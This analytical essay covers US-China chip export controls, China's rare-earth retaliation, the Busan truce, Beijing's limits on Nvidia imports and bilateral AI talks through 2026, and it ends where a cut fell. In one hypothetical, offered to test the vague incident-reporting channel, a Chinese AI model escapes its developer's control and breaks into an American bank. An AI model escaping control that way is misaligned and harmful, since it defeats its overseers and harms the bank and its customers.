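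The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's wide membership is weaker evidence than it looks that weaker states will accept second place. Most members gave up very little, because they had no weapons program and no prospect of one. For those that could have built a bomb, the most valuable part was probably that their neighbors made the same promise, which kept them equal to the rivals they worried about even as they accepted inferiority to distant powers. West Germany and Japan also had American protection.

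The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty could not assure India that its rival China would go without the bomb, since China had tested one in 1964 and would keep it. Indian officials condemned the treaty as "nuclear apartheid", and India carried out its own test in 1974. Pakistan and Israel also stayed out. The states most likely to refuse were those that could build a bomb and had a dangerous neighbor, and their consent matters most. India also lost less by refusing as time passed. In 2008 the countries that export nuclear technology agreed to sell it to India for civilian use, although India had never joined the treaty. This gave India much of what members that complied had received.

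Ukraine's experience would be a warning to any government asked to give up an advantage in return for promises. In 1994 it agreed to hand over the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory and join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a non-nuclear state, in return for security assurances from Russia, Britain and the United States. Those assurances did not protect it when Russia invaded twenty years later, though Ukraine may never have been able to use the weapons.

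### China's record on nuclear limits

China has held that countries with much larger nuclear arsenals must shrink theirs first. In October 2026 its disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, told a UN committee that the state with the largest arsenal should make "drastic and substantive reductions", according to Xinhua's *China calls for joint efforts to address risks, challenges in nuclear field* (2026). The Irish Times' *Of nuclear arms and men* (2026) notes that China has long argued it is too far behind the United States and Russia to belong in arms talks at all.

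Warhead counts support part of that argument. *What Xi, Trump, and Putin Should Agree on in Shenzhen* (Zhang, 2026) reports that China has about 620 warheads, more than twice as many as in 2019. The Pentagon expects it to have over 1,000 by 2030. The United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000. The Associated Press infers in *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) that China has less reason than the United States and Russia to accept limits.

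Chinese and American officials met to discuss nuclear arms control in November 2023. That same week, Maurer and Maurer predicted that Beijing would almost certainly rebuff Washington because it wanted near-parity first. China suspended the talks in July 2024, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. The prediction came true, but it remains unclear whether Maurer and Maurer were right about the motive. The arms sales may have been a pretext for a government content to wait, but Taiwan is also a real grievance.

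Xi, Trump and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, although Beijing had resisted making nuclear arms control the centerpiece, according to The Straits Times' *Trump's historic meeting with Xi, Putin headlines Asia trip* (2026). The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons had expired in February. In their statement, printed in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the three leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but they set no limits or dates and named no steps towards either goal.

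According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), Xi repeated China's call for the eventual destruction of all nuclear weapons but left out the usual demand for deep American and Russian cuts first. The omission may be a small opening, or it may mean very little, since Li had repeated the demand a month earlier. Daryl Kimball, the association's director, was unimpressed. He points out in *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that China, Russia and the United States, with Britain and France, made a stronger statement on disarmament in 2022 and have had a formal dialogue since 2010 without tangible results.

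Trump said on Fox News that morning that the Chinese had told him they would stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons, which he called a hard thing for him to do. His accounts are not always precise, and nobody has published such an offer. If the offer is genuine, though, China would accept a large inferiority on paper, because the United States would still have about five times as many warheads.

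China could also reach that ratio without an agreement. The United States now has about eight warheads for each Chinese one. If the Pentagon's forecast is right and the American arsenal stays the same size, the ratio will fall to about five to one by 2030. Chinese leaders have little reason to make concessions for a ratio they expect to reach by waiting.

Weaker states have accepted a disadvantage before. China signed the treaty banning all nuclear tests in 1996, after 45 tests of its own and more than 1,000 by the United States, which left China with far less data for designing new warheads. Neither country has ratified the treaty, and the United States now accuses China of testing again. But China was apparently willing to sign a rule that applied to everyone without first reaching equality.

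### What the cases support

The leader's strength seems to have helped it reach an agreement in 1922 but not in 1946, probably because of what it offered to give up each time. Hughes offered to stop a buildup that Japan feared, and both sides began scrapping ships at once. Baruch asked the Soviet Union to stop first and trust the United States to follow. John H. Maurer argues that China will not bargain seriously until its rulers are convinced that building more nuclear weapons brings no advantage. The 1922 agreement suggests that this is necessary, but the failure of the Baruch Plan suggests that it would not be enough.

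It also matters whether the weaker side thinks it can catch up. Japan signed in the 1920s, when it thought it could not, and left when it decided that the leader would not use its greater resources. The Soviet Union and India thought they could build the bomb and refused. China's leaders plainly believe that they can build both a larger nuclear force and a chip industry, which puts them closer to Stalin's position than to Katō's.

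John D. Maurer lists ways a state might come to sign a treaty that favors its rival. The rival might trick it, or its leader might need a diplomatic success at home. Each side might gain a different kind of advantage, as happened with ships and bases in 1922. The two sides might also disagree about who will benefit in the long run, which could happen with AI. A Chinese government that expected its own chips to be excellent by 2035 might sign a limit that an American government accepted because it expected those chips to still be poor. One of them would turn out to be wrong and would then want to leave the agreement.

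This evidence comes from a handful of cases, and they are not a fair sample because diplomats seldom formally propose a deal that they expect the other side to reject. Suppose a stronger state considers 20 unequal deals, drops 15 that its rival would refuse, proposes the other five and gets three. The historical record would show a success rate of 60 percent, although the rival would have accepted only 15 percent of the deals that the stronger state wanted. The Baruch Plan is famous partly because its rejection is unusually well documented. Most refusals probably took place in private, or were expected by officials who then decided not to ask. The cases can therefore show that a weaker power sometimes accepts less than equality, but not how often it would.

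These precedents also concern weapons that governments owned and could count. In AI, whether China would accept second place may depend on which gap the agreement covers. China is far behind in compute, so it might accept a smaller share under a compute limit, as Japan did with battleships, if the alternative was to fall further behind. Its models are much closer to American ones, so in an agreement about what models may do, it would probably insist on equal rules, as the Soviet Union did in 1972.

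## How has China retaliated, and what did it gain?

In 2025 China restricted exports of rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers need for powerful magnets. In the deal that followed, the United States suspended a new export rule and cut some tariffs, but it kept its main chip controls. It later offered China better chips, and China refused most of them.

China's hold on rare earths predates the chip controls. It refines about 90 percent of the world's supply, and in 2010 it held back shipments to Japan during a dispute over a fishing boat. The chip controls gave Beijing another reason to use rare earths as leverage, this time against the United States. They also gave it a legal model, and by late 2025 China had its own version of the licenses, blacklists and claims of jurisdiction over foreign-made goods that the United States was using against it.

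### Micron, gallium and germanium

Beijing began cautiously, with a complaint to the World Trade Organization in December 2022. On March 31, 2023, the day Japan announced limits on its own chipmaking equipment, China's internet regulator opened a security review of Micron, an American maker of memory chips. In May it told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying Micron's products, without explaining what was wrong with them. This did China little harm, because its companies could buy similar memory from South Korean and domestic suppliers.

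China also produces most of the world's gallium and germanium, which go into radar, fiber optics and some specialized chips. In July 2023, three days after the Netherlands published new limits on ASML's machines, Beijing announced that exporters would need licenses for both metals.

In December 2024, the day after the United States restricted high-bandwidth memory, China went from requiring export licenses to banning some exports to the United States. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) describes the rule, which in principle barred shipments of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials with military uses and imposed stricter checks on graphite. A week later, Chinese regulators opened an antitrust investigation of Nvidia. None of this persuaded the United States to relax a chip rule, and the Biden administration issued its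 broadest one the following month.

### Rare earths and the tariffs of April 2025

On April 4, 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began to require licenses for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. The same day it barred 11 American companies from trading with China or investing there, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026). That month it also banned exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to 16 American entities.

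The licenses had much more effect than the earlier measures. Within weeks some carmakers had stopped production lines for lack of magnets. The United States retaliated in May by restricting sales of chip-design software to China. In early July it lifted those restrictions after Beijing agreed to approve rare-earth exports faster. Later that month Washington agreed to let Nvidia resume H20 sales, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked that decision to the deal on magnets.

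By the summer of 2025, China had used its leverage over minerals to get at least one technology export control removed. But that control was only weeks old, and Washington had imposed it partly to have something to trade.

### The confrontation of autumn 2025

The next round began on September 29, 2025, when the Bureau of Industry and Security tried to close a loophole in its Entity List, which names foreign organizations that exporters need a license to supply. A listed company could often avoid the restrictions by buying through an unlisted subsidiary. The new rule extended the restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned by one or more listed companies, including, for example, a company in which two listed companies each held a 25 percent stake.

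This affiliates rule was reasonable as enforcement, but by the count of China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), it extended US restrictions to thousands of Chinese companies overnight. The ministry complained that the United States had introduced a string of new measures in the 20 days after trade talks in Madrid, including this rule and the addition of more Chinese companies to the Entity List.

China replied on October 9 with a package that Jones Day (2025) summarizes. It covered rare-earth technology, additional rare earths, superhard materials, some lithium batteries and graphite. It also blacklisted 14 foreign entities. The most ambitious part applied to goods that other countries made. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61*, a translation of the rule, sets out its reach:

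- A foreign company would need Beijing's permission to export certain products if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1 percent or more of their value. Ten dollars' worth in a $10,000 component would be enough.
- The same applied to listed items made abroad with Chinese rare-earth technology.
- Beijing would in principle refuse exports to foreign militaries, to companies on its own control lists and to subsidiaries in which those companies held 50 percent or more.

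Chinese officials would decide case by case on exports for making logic chips at 14 nanometers or below, for memory chips with at least 256 layers, and for AI research with potential military uses, according to Mayer Brown (2025). Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, calls these thresholds almost identical to the American ones. The 2022 US rule started at 128 layers for memory, but the resemblance is too close to be an accident, and China's 50 percent clause came ten days after the American one.

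Trump then announced an additional 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods and controls on exports of critical software. Caixin's *Beijing Defends Rare Earth Curbs as U.S. Threatens New Tariffs* (2025) reported that China's commerce ministry vowed to retaliate. The research firm Trivium China (2025) judged that Beijing would no longer settle for a pause in tariff increases and wanted Washington to stop all hostile measures during talks.

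They reached a deal within three weeks. Negotiators settled the outline in Kuala Lumpur, and Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on October 30. The table follows the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) and the Chinese account in Porylo's *China Lays Out Details Of U.S. Agreement*.

| Subject | What the United States agreed to do | What China agreed to do |
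|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Suspend the affiliates rule for a year | Suspend the October 9 controls for a year |
| Tariffs | Remove 10 percentage points and keep another 24 suspended | Suspend the tariffs it had imposed in retaliation since March |
| Shipping | Suspend its measures against Chinese shipping for a year | Remove its countermeasures |
| Minerals | Nothing specific | Issue general licenses for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite |
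| Chip companies | Nothing specific | End its investigations of US firms in the chip supply chain |

China also promised to buy soybeans and to limit exports of chemicals used to make fentanyl. The investigations it agreed to end included antitrust and anti-dumping cases, some of which it had opened only that September.

Beijing gave up less than the White House claimed when it described the general licenses as the de facto removal of every mineral control China had imposed since 2023. China suspended the October rules without repealing them and kept the licensing system it set up in April. The ban on dual-use exports to American military users also stayed in force, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). The 16 American entities can receive dual-use goods again, but Chinese exporters still have to apply for each license,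 according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

In November 2026 both governments extended the truce by only two months. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the American suspension of the affiliates rule to January 10, 2027. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported that the Chinese suspension of the October controls ends on the same day. The matching dates show that each side still makes the suspension of its own rule conditional on the suspension of the other's.

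### Which side did the controls bring to the table?

Supporters of the chip controls expect them to make China more willing to bargain, but in 2025 China's own export controls did at least as much to make the United States willing. Washington gave up its new affiliates rule soon after Beijing threatened the supply of rare earths, although officials had justified the rule on national security grounds. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University writes in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (2026) that the rare-earth controls "spooked" the Trump administration into a détente over technology.

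The export-control part of the Busan deal, however, was closer to a draw. Each side suspended a measure that was about a month old or less, returning both roughly to their mid-September positions. Trump had also threatened a 100 percent tariff, so American pressure may have contributed to China's retreat. China's clearest gain was that Washington learned how much harm China could do in response to a new restriction. That may explain some of the administration's later caution, including the possible delay in acting against Megaspeed.

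Counter-leverage can improve a rival's terms even if using it would hurt the rival too. In the earlier bargaining example, a rival with a 0.25 chance of winning gets 0.20 per period without a deal, and the leader gets 0.70. If they split the difference, the rival's share is 0.25. Now suppose that without a deal the rival would withhold minerals, reducing the leader's payoff from 0.70 to 0.60 and its own from 0.20 to 0.17. A deal could then give the rival anything from 0.17 to 0.40, and splitting the difference would give it 0.285. The bargaining range has also more than doubled because both sides have more to lose, which could be why the two governments settled so quickly.

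The advantage shrinks if the leader finds other suppliers. If the leader would lose only 0.02 without Chinese minerals, the rival's share falls to 0.245, slightly less than it would get without the threat. Trump signed agreements on critical minerals with Japan, Malaysia and Thailand on the trip that took him to Busan. American dependence on Chinese minerals may therefore fade, as may China's dependence on American chips, and each government has given the other a reason to reduce its dependence quickly.

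### Chip controls or tariffs?

The dates suggest that the chip controls provoked only some of China's retaliation. Its measures in 2023 and 2024 closely followed restrictions on chips or chipmaking machines, but they were fairly narrow and gained China nothing. The rare-earth licensing requirements of April 2025, which did the most damage, were a response to tariffs. China would probably have imposed them even if Nvidia had been allowed to sell it any chip.

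The chip controls were probably only one of several causes of China's October retaliation. Beijing was also angry about the affiliates rule, an export control that covered companies in many industries, and about fees on Chinese ships. The chip controls clearly influenced the form of the October rules, which copied their thresholds and their reach over foreign goods.

Recent events also suggest that tighter chip controls do not automatically lead to retaliation. On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese companies' access to rented compute. Eight days later, China extended its suspension of the gallium and germanium ban until January 27 rather than letting the ban return. Ryan Hass of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Business Times' *AI chips, rare earths and trade* (2026), thinks China wants to prolong a "fragile stability" for as long as it can. But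 the extension is short, so Beijing can still respond early in 2027.

China has also failed to trade its minerals for relief from the main chip controls. The terms of the Busan deal do not mention the 2022 to 2024 restrictions on chipmaking machines and memory. The US trade representative said chip controls did not come up when Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). The one apparent concession was permission to buy the H200, which Reuters describes as part of a licensing arrangement that the two governments negotiated. Reuters also credits months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, so the rare-earth threat may not have been decisive.

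### The chips China turned away

China had a chance to buy Nvidia's H20 chips from July 2025. That month Lutnick said on television that the United States was selling China only its fourth-best chip and wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology. On July 31 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to ask whether the H20 could be tracked or shut down remotely, which Nvidia denied. Officials then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip. Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, down from $4.6 billion two quarters earlier.

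The H200 was a far better offer. By May 11, 2026, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. The figures come from license records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) published in November. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

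*US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, a US commerce official, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. In August ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000. To help Chinese chipmakers, Beijing wanted the two companies to keep the rest outside the mainland, according to *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

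Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that by November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large imports (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). Those chips have roughly two-thirds of the raw computing power that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in all of 2026.

The reported stockpile seems too large to be consistent with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia's licensed sales in the quarter to October 25 were $2.4 billion, which at $25,000 per chip is fewer than 100,000 chips. Either the sources overestimated the stockpile or most of it reached Hong Kong in some other way. Even a much smaller stockpile would show that Beijing was keeping out chips that Chinese companies wanted.

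Chinese orders for the H200 were scarce largely because buyers could not count on getting approval from their own government. On November 20, U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attributed the "paucity of orders" to China's attempt to build its own chips, and thought China was probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But demand was not weak. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan, roughly $900,000, for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier.

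### Why would Beijing refuse?

Security fears probably played a part. American lawmakers had proposed that exporters put location tracking in advanced chips, so the regulator's question to Nvidia was reasonable. But China's largest internet companies have received tens of thousands of H200s, and officials have allowed them to use more in Hong Kong. A government convinced that the chips contained a dangerous back door probably wouldn't allow either.

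A wish to protect Chinese chipmakers explains the details better. In July, Chinese officials told companies that they could get permission to buy H200s for training, fewer than 200,000 in total, but should give priority to Chinese processors for running finished models. That division suits Huawei, whose chips run models much better than they train them. Bresnick reports similar rules telling data centers to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese producers and factories to buy half of their tools domestically. By rationing imports, Beijing guarantees customers for Huawei while still letting the developers who most need Nvidia's chips buy some.

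A fear of dependence would produce a similar pattern. If Washington cut off supplies, a developer could finish a training run on the chips it had, but a service with hundreds of millions of users would need new ones as it grew. Washington's reversals over the H20 gave Beijing a clear example of this risk. Bresnick argues that China knows Washington could cut off advanced chips at any time, even when it temporarily allows sales. Copeland's theory of trade expectations predicts the same reaction. Nvidia's unexplained halt to H200 shipments must have strengthened the argument for relying on Huawei.

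China still accepts some dependence on American suppliers. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card, with a combined list price of over $35 billion, and Chinese companies rent American chips abroad. Bresnick describes Beijing's approach as a portfolio in which it buys what it needs for now while building a replacement. On his account, selling China more chips would not keep it dependent.

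Beijing may also have been bargaining. Turning down the H200 made the chip less valuable as an American concession, and Beijing could hope for a better offer, such as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips or relief from the controls on machines. Little direct evidence supports this, and the silence about chip controls at the May summit counts against it. If Beijing had mainly wanted better chips, it could also have bought H200s while holding out for more. Protection and fear of dependence therefore seem to explain most of the refusal, and both would give Beijing a reason to turn down part of a future offer too.

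### What China's official language can show

In March 2023 Xi told business delegates at China's annual political meetings that Western countries led by the United States were pursuing all-round "containment", encirclement and suppression of China. He did not single out chips in that sentence. In October 2025 a commerce ministry spokesperson was more specific, accusing the United States of "abusing export control" and stretching the idea of national security, and naming chips and chipmaking equipment among the products affected, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2025).

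These statements show China's public position, and officials who must follow it will find it harder to treat a chip rule as a narrow military precaution. They are poor evidence of what Xi privately believes. Chinese leaders accused the United States of containment long before 2022, over Taiwan and American alliances in Asia, so they would probably do so again whatever the purpose of the chip rules. The accusation is also useful because it wins sympathy abroad, justifies subsidies at home and lets Beijing present its own export controls as self-defense.

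Beijing's willingness to leave badly needed chips in Hong Kong is better evidence, because doing so slows China's own AI companies. It suggests that officials really expect American supply to be unreliable. But a government that only wanted to enrich its chipmakers might do the same, and officials could distrust American supply without believing that the United States wants to hold China back forever.

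## Have the controls made China less willing to negotiate about AI?

China has kept attending talks about AI despite the controls. Its officials objected to them at the first formal meeting in 2024 and have continued to object since. In November 2026, Xi met Trump three days after the US Commerce Department filed a new chip rule, and the two agreed that humans should be involved in major military decisions. But none of their agreements so far has required either government to give up much, and the US government has shown no interest in stricter ones. The talks are therefore fairly good evidence that China will discuss AI while the controls are in force, but they are poor evidence of which agreements it would sign.

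### California, Geneva and Lima

The United States and China first agreed to talk about AI just after the United States tightened its chip controls. In October 2023 it closed several loopholes in the rules. Two weeks later, at a summit in Britain, China joined the United States and more than two dozen other countries in signing the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on the risks of advanced AI. In mid-November Presidents Biden and Xi met in California and agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI.

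Those talks took place in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The American delegation raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese delegation protested against US restrictions on China's AI industry. A week earlier Washington had revoked some of the licenses under which Intel and Qualcomm supplied Huawei. The two sides issued no joint statement. In August they said they would hold a second round, but they had not done so when Biden left office.

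The Geneva talks are the best evidence for critics of the controls, since China used the meeting to complain about chips and the talks then stalled. But American officials had said beforehand that the controls were not up for negotiation, so China could not expect its complaint to change them. The US election was also six months away, which gave Beijing a reason to wait for the next president.

Biden and Xi did agree in Lima that November that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already made that commitment. China had been reluctant, and in September it had declined to endorse a broader declaration on military AI that about 60 countries supported. So China moved towards the American position within days of a US order that stopped TSMC from supplying some advanced chips to Chinese customers. The United States issued the rule on high-bandwidth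 memory sixteen days after the Lima meeting. Beijing retaliated with its ban on mineral exports but did not withdraw from the nuclear statement.

More than a year passed before the leaders took up AI again. The two governments spent much of 2025 fighting over tariffs, and the Busan truce was about trade.

### Beijing and Washington, 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but, according to Stan, signed nothing. The United States had recently eased the controls by licensing H200 sales, so if anger about the controls had been the main obstacle, this would have been a good moment for an agreement.

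The tightening resumed within weeks, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued guidance on May 31 reminding exporters that they needed licenses to supply advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies, including those outside China. China's commerce ministry urged Washington to correct its "erroneous practices" but made no threats, according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026). China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026) reported that Beijing announced steps against US restrictions in early August. The two governments still discussed AI in September, despite both disputes.

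The two governments discussed AI during a round of trade talks in the United States, a few days before Xi's state visit to Washington. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations. Diplomats and security officials had held the earlier talks in Geneva. This time AI was handled by the officials who negotiate tariffs and minerals, led on the American side by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. That makes it easier to link AI to other subjects, but also easier for a dispute over soybeans to delay a discussion of AI accidents.

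The Washington summit produced the most concrete results so far. The two governments set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed on a channel for reporting serious incidents to each other. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Beijing seemed pleased with the dialogue and called it an "important pathway", as quoted in The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

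The incident channel is still vague. The United States had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, but the White House fact sheet does not define an incident, as Stan points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). It is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other, according to Berkowitz in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

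If a Chinese model escaped its developer's control and broke into an American bank, Chinese officials might want to warn Washington, but a warning would also reveal what the model could do and who had failed to contain it. Without an agreed definition of a serious incident, they could stay silent and later say that this one had not seemed serious enough. A hotline would also be useless if one side didn't answer. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

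The dialogue is officially called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because Trump prefers that term and, according to the White House, Xi agreed to use it. US regulations now follow an executive order that replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout. The dialogue therefore covers ordinary AI as well as superintelligence in the usual sense. This could cause problems in a treaty, because a limit on "super intelligence" might apply to a chatbot or to something that nobody has built.

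### The November rule and the Shenzhen summit

On November 10, 2026, Bessent said in New York that the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Within a week, his department had helped write a rule that Beijing called economic coercion.

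The rule restricts the computing power that Chinese companies can rent abroad. Reports give several dates for it, which are all correct:

- November 15 is the date on the press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).
- On November 16 the Bureau filed the rule for public inspection, and most news reports date it from then.
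- On November 19 the rule took effect. The legal text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), ties this to publication in the Federal Register, and Morrison Foerster confirms the date.
- February 17, 2027 is 90 days later. Data centers that already supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies need a license by then to continue.

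The rule therefore became law on the day Trump and Xi met, but existing Chinese customers may not feel much of it until February.

American politics probably explains the rule's timing better than diplomacy does. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to a scandal at Nvidia. The New York Times had reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had an affair with a businesswoman whom US security services suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. China's foreign ministry called the spying accusation groundless, and Nvidia said its board had no reason to think that secrets had leaked, but Huang resigned. Morrison Foerster notes that people also expected Congress to scrutinize the administration's handling of chip smuggling.

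Beijing could not be sure of any of that. The press release attributed the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, so the official in charge of the AI dialogue shared responsibility for it. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule as a way to protect "America's lead in the AI race", according to the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). A Chinese official who already thought the controls were meant to keep China behind would have found plenty of support for that view.

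Two Chinese ministries responded on November 17. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reported that the foreign ministry promised "necessary measures". According to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), the commerce ministry was more careful, threatening countermeasures only if Washington persisted and asking for consultation and cooperation in the same statement. This still went further than its response in June, when it only protested.

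Both ministries also accused the United States of going against understandings the two sides had already reached, though neither named a promise that the rule broke. The accusation may do more harm than the threat, because any lasting deal would depend on American promises, and Chinese officials now say publicly that Washington does not keep its president's agreements.

The summit went ahead anyway. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, and that the two talked for an hour on November 19. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. The rules themselves have not yet been written. Trump said he and Xi had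 also discussed superintelligence with great interest, though he did not define it.

Bessent described the military pledge in three different ways on television the next day. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not act alone in "major military actions", and finally that no major operation should begin without a human, AsiaOne reported. The last version would allow AI to choose every target after an officer had approved the start of a campaign. Neither side has explained how the pledge will work, as Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

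It is unclear whether the dialogue due by November took place. Bessent had presented the Shenzhen summit as the occasion for advancing it, and the leaders discussed AI there, but neither government seems to have announced a separate session or an exchange of testing methods. Officials may have met quietly, or both sides may have counted the summit as the dialogue.

Beijing does not appear to have carried out its threat by early December, and it has kept its ban on gallium and germanium exports suspended. But China could retaliate without announcing it, for example by processing rare-earth licenses more slowly, and it has reasons to wait. The trade truce and the suspension of the ban both expire in January, and the public can comment on the American rule until January 19. Until those dates have passed, threatening to retaliate is probably more useful to Beijing than retaliating.

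### What the agreements cost

A government that accepts inspectors in its data centers reveals much more about its intentions than one that endorses a principle it already holds. The results of the talks can be graded by what they would make each side give up:

- **0:** discussion without a result
- **1:** a promise to talk, a shared principle or a hotline
- **2:** an exchange of useful technical knowledge, such as methods for testing models
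- **3:** limits on what either side may build or do
- **4:** limits that foreign inspectors can check

| Meeting | Controls beforehand | What China did | What the two sides agreed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, November 2023 | Tightened in October | Accepted talks on AI | To hold the talks | 1 |
| Geneva, May 2024 | Tightened a week earlier, for Huawei | Protested against US restrictions | Nothing | 0 |
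| Lima, November 2024 | Tightened days earlier, for TSMC's Chinese customers | Accepted a principle it had resisted | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | 1 |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Eased in January | Discussed guardrails | Nothing | 0 |
| Washington, September 2026 | Mixed, with licensed H200 sales but stricter guidance | Protested in June, announced countermeasures in August, then held AI talks | A regular dialogue and an incident channel | 1 |
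| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Tightened three days earlier | Threatened countermeasures and hosted the summit | Human involvement in major military decisions, and a promise of minimum guardrails | 1 |

Nothing in the table scores above 1. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expected would score 2, because knowing how a rival tests its models can help a country improve its own.

An agreement that commits China to little is weak evidence that it would accept real limits on AI. In an invented example, an observer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that China would accept such limits. A government that would accept them signs a statement about human control 95 percent of the time, and one that would not signs it 80 percent of the time, because signing commits it to so little. After China signs, the observer should raise the estimate only to 34 percent. Three such statements would raise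 it to only 42 percent, even if each were independent evidence. If China instead accepted inspections, which a willing government would do 60 percent of the time and an unwilling one 5 percent, the estimate should rise from 30 to 84 percent.

The pledge about military AI required especially little of China, which did not have to give up anything it was known to want. The Communist Party has always insisted on controlling the army and would hardly want to hand major decisions to a machine. The pledge could still be useful if it encouraged officers on both sides to keep a human in charge during a crisis.

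### Did tightening lead to refusal?

Refusals were no more common after a tightening, although they should have been if the controls make China less willing to negotiate. The two sides agreed on something at three of the four meetings that followed a tightening, and at one of the other two. No agreement followed the only clear easing.

That pattern is too weak to support the opposite conclusion, because it comes from only six meetings, held under two American presidents with very different China policies. It also depends on counting an order to a single Taiwanese company as a tightening before the Lima meeting, which a reasonable person might not do. If that order isn't counted, the two sides agreed at two of the three meetings that followed a tightening and at two of the three that did not.

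The table probably also understates how much the controls can damage talks, because officials choose when to tighten them. If they hold back rules they think would wreck a summit, the rules issued just before one will be those China was likely to tolerate. Officials may have delayed restricting Megaspeed for this reason. The November rule is a slightly better test than most, since a scandal at Nvidia seems to have prompted it. But Bessent, whose department helped write the rule, was about to fly to Shenzhen and presumably did not expect it to ruin his trip.

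China suspended nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 because of Taiwan, which shows that it is willing to break off a dialogue to make a point. As of November 2026, it had not publicly suspended the AI talks because of chip controls, and it had agreed to a second round of them only a month after suspending the nuclear talks. Beijing may care less about chips than about Taiwan, or it may find the AI talks more useful than the nuclear ones.

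Supporters of the controls need to show that the American lead gets the United States better terms. Lima is their best example, because China accepted an American position soon after losing access to some chips, but there is no sign that the loss influenced its decision. China's later agreements with Trump apply equally to both countries, and a country with no lead could have obtained them. Supporters can fairly answer that Chinese models are only months behind, so the United States does not yet have a large enough lead for their argument to apply. That would explain why the terms are no better, but it also means that four years of controls have not yet produced the leverage.

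### Other reasons to keep talking

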